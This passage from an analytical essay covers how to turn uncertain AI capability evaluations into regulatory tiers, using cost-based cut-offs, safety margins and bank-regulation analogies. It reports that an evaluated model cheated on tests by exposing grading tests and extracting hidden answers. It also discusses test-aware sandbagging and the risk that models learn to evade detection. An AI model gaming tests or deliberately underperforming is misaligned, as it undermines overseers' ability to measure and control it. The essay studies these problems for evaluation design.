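Counting the steps completed in each attempt gives evaluators more information than counting only finished attacks. The older version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Counting only finished attacks discards that difference, because an attempt that stops at step 31 scores the same as one that stops at step 1. But steps aren't equally hard, and a model that always gets stuck before the last one never takes over the network. Evaluators therefore still need the completion rate if the tier is about complete attacks.

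Even an exact completion rate would not show how well the model can attack a defended network, because the mock network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but could not say whether it can attack well-defended ones.

### Three time horizons for one model

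The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the number of attempts. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

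| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose a tier started at eight hours, as in METR's template. If METR counts cheating as failure, the interval includes eight hours and the result looks inconclusive, but if it discards those attempts, the whole interval is above eight hours.

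How to score a stolen answer depends partly on what the tier measures. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can program, but it may have shown that it can break into a computer system, which is evidence for a cyber tier. Evaluators should decide how to score such attempts before the test, because afterwards they will know which choice produces the tier they prefer.

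METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI ability. That conclusion is reasonable for a threshold as distant as fully automated research. The same evidence would be much less convincing for a threshold close to the model's estimated ability, especially as OpenAI supplied some of it.

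A rough measurement can be enough when a model's score is far from the edge of a tier. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, but all of it is below eight hours. Evaluators with a limited budget should therefore run a few attempts on every model and many more only on those near an edge.

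### Errors that more attempts don't remove

Statistical intervals cover only the luck involved in a limited sample. A fuller description of a test result is

Observed score = true ability − shortfall + random error

The shortfall is the ability that the test failed to draw out. Repeating the test reduces random error but not the shortfall, so 100 badly run attempts give a precise score that is still too low. CSIS lists prompts, tools, supporting software, time and the user's expertise among the things that change a model's performance.

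AISI knowingly accepts lower scores in its time-horizon tests so that it can compare results over time. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses simple supporting software. On the mock network, where models could use 100 million tokens, scores were still rising at the limit. An attacker has no reason to stop at AISI's limit, so a tier based on the capped score would understate the danger.

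Without the limit, AISI's tasks are so easy for the best models that it can't calculate a horizon at all. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview always completed the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours. GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. A test like this can show that a model's horizon is above an eight-hour edge, but it can't distinguish a 15-hour horizon from a 100-hour one.

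The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If a task labelled as eight hours would take experts only six, every model that completes it gets too high a score.

A model that recognises a test can add to the shortfall by holding back, as OpenAI found when it instructed Astra to do so. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. The visible result was cheating, which would raise a score if evaluators counted it as success, but the same awareness would let a model score low deliberately. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, but said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

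Most of these errors make a model seem less capable than it is, although cheating and badly timed tasks can make it seem more capable. Evaluators who treat the observed score as the most likely true score will therefore tend to put models in tiers that are too low.

### From a success curve to a level

Irregular, the security evaluation company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, has published a way to turn many results into one level. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* sets it out in these steps:

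1. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty and run each task several times.
2. They calculate the model's success rate at each difficulty and plot the rates as a curve. It usually stays near 100% for easy tasks, falls over a middle range and ends near zero.
3. They choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. That difficulty is the model's capability level.

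Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information, but argues that people making decisions often need one. How much it loses depends on the success rate chosen. Two invented models show the effect:

| Difficulty | Model C succeeds | Model D succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 0% | 8% |

If evaluators draw straight lines between the points, model C crosses 10% at a difficulty of about 4.2 and model D at about 4.3, so D gets the higher level. C crosses 50% at 3.2 and D at 1.7. Model C is far more reliable on ordinary tasks, while D occasionally succeeds at the hardest ones.

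Which model is more dangerous depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Measuring capability at a low success rate therefore suits threats such as searching for software flaws, where failures do the attacker little harm. A higher rate makes more sense for attacks in which the first failure alerts the defenders. METR uses 50% and AISI focuses on 80%, so levels from different organisations can't be compared until each states its rate.

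Irregular then compares the levels with a threat model. An attack may have several routes, each needing a different set of abilities, and a model poses the risk if it meets every requirement of at least one. Irregular's example is an AI system that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A model that can only write convincing phishing emails is irrelevant to that threat, but the risk changes dramatically if it also knows the basics of exploiting flaws and moving between computers.

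The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's general ability. The index also estimates how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Unlike training compute, such an index can reflect gains from later training and better methods.

A general capability index would make a poor legal trigger for strict duties. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no score corresponds to a particular amount of harm. Weak results in some areas can offset a strong result in another, so a specialist model with dangerous skill in virology could have a low overall score. The scores also depend on each other, so adding a benchmark or a new model can change an existing model's score, and its developer could acquire new duties without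 having done anything. A regulator could reasonably use a general index, alongside compute, to choose which models to examine, but should base the tier on tests of the dangerous ability.

### When doubt should put a model in the higher tier

A developer can make two mistakes near an edge. It can put a model in a tier that is too high and waste money on safeguards, or put it in one that is too low and leave a dangerous ability unguarded. Let W be the cost of the first mistake, M the cost of the second, and p the probability that the model's true ability is above the edge. Choosing the higher tier has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and choosing the lower tier has an expected cost of p × M. The higher tier is better when

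p > W / (W + M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50% and the developer should choose whichever tier is more likely to be correct. If placing a model too low is nine times as bad as placing it too high, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The developer should then choose the higher tier whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being correct, even if the lower one is more likely.

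The older version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the newer version in six. If evaluators start by treating every completion rate as equally likely, the probability that the true rate is above 50% is about 11% for the older version and about 73% for the newer one. Under the rule, a 10% cut-off puts both in the higher tier, although one fewer success would have lowered the older version's probability to about 3% and put it in the lower tier. If placing a model too low is as bad as placing it too high, the cut-off is 50%, and only the newer version belongs in the higher tier. Both probabilities would be higher if the test understates what the models can do.

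The rule can also use measurements that are too poor to publish as estimates. All three of METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were above eight hours. If a tier for that kind of task started at eight hours, the model would belong in it at any cut-off up to 50%, even though METR can't say whether its horizon is 11 hours or 270.

OpenAI followed an informal version of this rule when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level of ability. Being unable to rule something out could mean a probability of 2% or 40%, and a 10% cut-off would separate those two cases. A stated probability would be a rough judgement, but outsiders could compare it with later evidence.

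Estimating the costs is harder than applying the formula, and developers have a conflict of interest. A company pays for unnecessary safeguards through delays and lost sales, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Suppose the harm is nine times the cost of the safeguards, but the company expects to bear only a ninth of that harm. Unnecessary safeguards and missing ones would then cost the company the same amount, so it would wait for a probability of 50% before adding safeguards, when 10% would be better for society. A regulator could correct this by setting the cut-off itself.

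Treating a missed danger as far worse than an unneeded safeguard also causes trouble. If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as guarding a harmless one, the cut-off for the top tier is a 1% chance that the model is above the edge. Few tests can make evaluators 99% sure that a capable model is below an edge, so nearly every new model would enter the top tier, and the tier would no longer help anyone decide where safeguards matter most. This is a reason to invest in better tests and to estimate the harm of over-classification accurately, including how strict safeguards obstruct defenders and researchers.

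Another weakness of the formula is that it treats every missed model as equally harmful. A model with a true score of 201 is barely more dangerous than one at 199, so missing it does little harm. Missing a model at 290 would be much worse. If two models each have a 10% chance of being above the edge, but only one could be far above it, the case for extra safeguards is stronger for that one. Where evaluators can estimate harm at each score, they should compare the average harm the safeguards would prevent with the burden the safeguards impose.

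### Safety margins

A safety margin makes a tier's duties apply from a score below the tier's edge. Caputo and colleagues recommend larger margins where measurement error is larger. They also recommend larger margins in higher tiers, where the potential harm is more severe, and a higher burden of proof for developers who want to shrink them.

Both recommendations follow from the cost rule. Suppose measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, and evaluators have no other information about the model. A model whose observed score is 1.28σ below the edge then has a 10% chance of having a true score above it. If σ is 10 points, the margin is about 13 points, so a tier with an edge at 200 should begin to apply at an observed score of 187. A less reliable test with a σ of 20 would need a margin of about 26 points. In a higher tier, where placing a model too low might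 be 99 times as bad as placing it too high, the cut-off is 1% and the margin grows to 2.33σ.

This covers only random error. The European code also requires signatories to allow for other sources of uncertainty. METR's template, based mainly on the code, includes margins for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, improvements after the evaluation, and users who get around the safeguards. For the first, METR suggests looking at how far earlier tests fell short.

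The last allowance should be made in the release decision, because a tier based on capability describes risk before safeguards. The other two can substantially lower the point at which a tier starts. If a tier starts at eight hours and testers typically find only two-thirds of a model's true horizon, they should act at a measured horizon of about 5.3 hours. If the model's horizon could also double before the next test, they should act at about 2.7 hours. These figures are invented, but Mythos Preview's completion count did double between two versions of the same model.

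Margins that compound this way put many weaker models in the higher tier, so a developer should state how much each allowance contributes. It can then test more often if most of the margin comes from later improvements, or pay for better testing if most comes from the shortfall. A developer that has already used the cost rule to set its margin shouldn't apply it again to put models just below the margin in the higher tier, because that would count the same caution twice.

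A margin only moves the edge. Models that score 186 and 187 now get different safeguards, and people can still dispute a one-point difference.

### Different edges for entering and leaving

A model very close to an edge may change tier each time someone tests it. If its true score is exactly 200 and the errors are random, each test is equally likely to put it on either side. Over four tests, it would change tier at least once about seven times in eight.

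Designers could reduce this by setting a lower edge for leaving a tier than for entering it. For example, a model might enter tier 3 at 200 and leave only if it scored below 180. If its scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a model with a true score of 200 would have about a 2% chance of leaving on any retest.

This matters less for AI models than for banks or factories, because a finished model rarely becomes less capable. Its assessed level might still fall if the developer removed dangerous knowledge or a regulator updated the baseline. A separate exit edge would then stop the developer from removing safeguards after one lucky score. But two equally capable models could be subject to different requirements because one had entered the tier earlier. Requiring the same evidence for both, such as several new tests by outside evaluators, would reduce that unfairness by giving the older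 model a realistic way to leave.

Developers can also abuse repeated testing if they can choose which result to report. A model whose true score is one standard deviation above an edge has about a 16% chance of scoring below it in a single test. A developer that runs five tests has a 58% chance of getting at least one score below the edge, which it could then report. Developers should have to report every test and base the tier on all of them.

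### What bank regulators did about cliffs

Bank regulators have tried to soften fixed edges by narrowing the bands. The largest global banks must hold extra capital because their failure could damage the whole financial system. US rules set this surcharge as a percentage of a bank's risk-adjusted assets. Banks calculate a score by two methods, and the higher resulting surcharge applies.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes the current bands, which under the second method cover 100 points each, starting with 130 to 229. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point from one band to the next, so a bank's surcharge would be 1% at a score of 229 and 1.5% at 230. If the bank had $1 trillion in risk-adjusted assets, that one point would require another $5 billion of capital, while growing from 130 to 229 would require no extra capital.

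The Fed calls these jumps "cliff effects". In March 2026 it replaced its 2023 proposal for narrower bands with a new one that would also narrow them. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) gives the new steps as 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points), so the same bank would need $1 billion more at each step. If the surcharge kept rising at its present rate, each band would cover 20 points of the score.

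The change isn't yet in force, so the 100-point bands still apply. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that on 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finalise the surcharge rules shortly, but she gave no date.

Jones Day also expects the proposal to lower the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%, though this reflects changes to how the Fed calculates scores as well as the width of the bands. Narrower bands don't have to weaken a scheme, since designers can choose steps that keep the average the same. But because a technical change can come with a lower overall requirement, a developer that replaced two AI tiers with ten should publish how its existing models would fare under both versions.

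Narrow bands work best when scores are accurate. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a model in the middle of a 20-point band has about a 32% chance of scoring in a different band, compared with almost no chance in the middle of a 100-point band. Mistakes matter less with narrow bands but are much more common. The 95% intervals for the Mythos Preview results cover about half of all possible completion rates, so bands of ten percentage points would imply more precision than the test has.

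The Fed also wants to stop banks from improving their scores temporarily. Banks now report several parts of the score as they stand at the end of the year, so a bank can shrink a risky activity for a few days and expand it again in January. The Fed has proposed that banks report averages of daily or monthly values for these items instead. An AI developer could similarly test a model just before a stage of training that makes it more capable. Testing at unannounced times would make this harder.

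Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed has decided to average banks' stress test results over two years. The tests simulate a crisis to estimate how much money each bank would lose, and the results affect how much capital it must hold. If the errors in the two years are independent, averaging reduces the random error by about 29%.

Evaluators should average repeated attempts by the same version of an AI model but not scores from different versions, because an older version's low score could offset a newer version's high one. Mythos Preview's two completion rates average 45%, which is below the hypothetical 50% edge even though the newer version scored 60%.

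Fixed edges can also become outdated. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) describes Bowman's complaint that asset thresholds left unchanged for years can push a simple bank into a tier meant for complex ones merely because it has grown. The EU's compute threshold has a similar problem. The Fed's remedy is to adjust scores for economic growth, because it regards a bank's systemic risk as relative to the size of the economy. This doesn't transfer well to capability tiers, because if a model can help someone release a pathogen, the number of victims doesn't fall when the average model improves.

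### Duties that rise with the score

Designers can avoid a sudden jump in duties at a tier's edge by making a duty increase with every point of the score. This works for duties that come in amounts, such as the hours experts spend attacking a model before release or the share of its conversations that staff review.

Suppose tier 2 requires 1,000 hours of expert attacks and tier 3 requires 2,000. A sloped rule that gives the same results in the middle of each tier is

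Hours = 10 × score − 500

The table compares four designs. The margin is the 13 points calculated above, and the narrow bands apply the sloped rule at the midpoint of each 20-point band.

| Observed score | Fixed edge at 200 | Fixed edge with margin | 20-point bands | Sloped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| 185 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| 189 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,390 |
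| 198 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,480 |
| 202 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,520 |
| 290 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

The sloped rule treats the models at 198 and 202 almost alike and requires much more work on the model at 290. It doesn't reduce measurement error, though. A 10-point error changes the required work by 100 hours for every model, whereas a fixed edge gives most models the right number of hours and a few 1,000 too many or too few.

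The sloped rule also has no safety margin. If placing a model too low is worse than placing it too high, the rule's designers should add a margin to the observed score before calculating the hours.

Many important safeguards can't increase gradually with a model's score. A developer can't usefully release 60% of a model's weights, and half-finished protection against theft may stop nobody. Even when a safeguard can increase gradually, its benefit doesn't always increase in proportion, because the first 500 hours of test attacks probably find more weaknesses than the next 500. A scheme could use fixed edges, with margins, for decisions about weights and release, and increase testing, monitoring and reporting continuously with the score. A model at 290 would then get more scrutiny than one at 202 without needing its own tier.

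### Gaming, clarity and enforcement

Fixed edges give the few developers just above them a strong incentive to score lower. Lowering a score from 202 to 198 saves 1,000 hours of work under the fixed edge but only 40 under the sloped rule. These developers might stop looking for better ways to use their models, or choose a token limit at which the models do slightly worse. Such choices are hard to distinguish from ordinary decisions about how to run a test.

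With a continuous score, the incentive to score lower is smaller than it is near a fixed edge, but every developer has it. Any developer can save 100 hours by reducing its score by 10 points, so any score may lead to a dispute. A regulator with a small staff might therefore prefer fixed edges, since it could concentrate its own testing on the models near them.

A small number of tiers is also clearer. Staff, customers and journalists can understand that a model is in tier 3 and look up what that requires. A score of 214, with an error of 20 points either way and a separate formula for each duty, gives specialists more information but is harder for anyone else to use. Developers can publish the tier together with the score, its uncertainty and the distance to the next edge.

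Limited precision causes the most difficulty in enforcement. If a law applies to models whose true ability is above 200, a regulator has to prove that a model at 202 is above the line, which no test can establish. A law could instead apply to any model that scores at least 187 under a specified procedure. A court could then check whether the developer followed the procedure and what score the model got. The procedure would have to fix the number of attempts, the token limit, the success rate at which the score is read from the curve, and the treatment of cheating, since each could decide the result.

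Because tests go out of date quickly, legislators would have to leave the procedure to a regulator. They could still set the level of ability and the acceptable risk of error, and the regulator would recalculate the margin for each new test.
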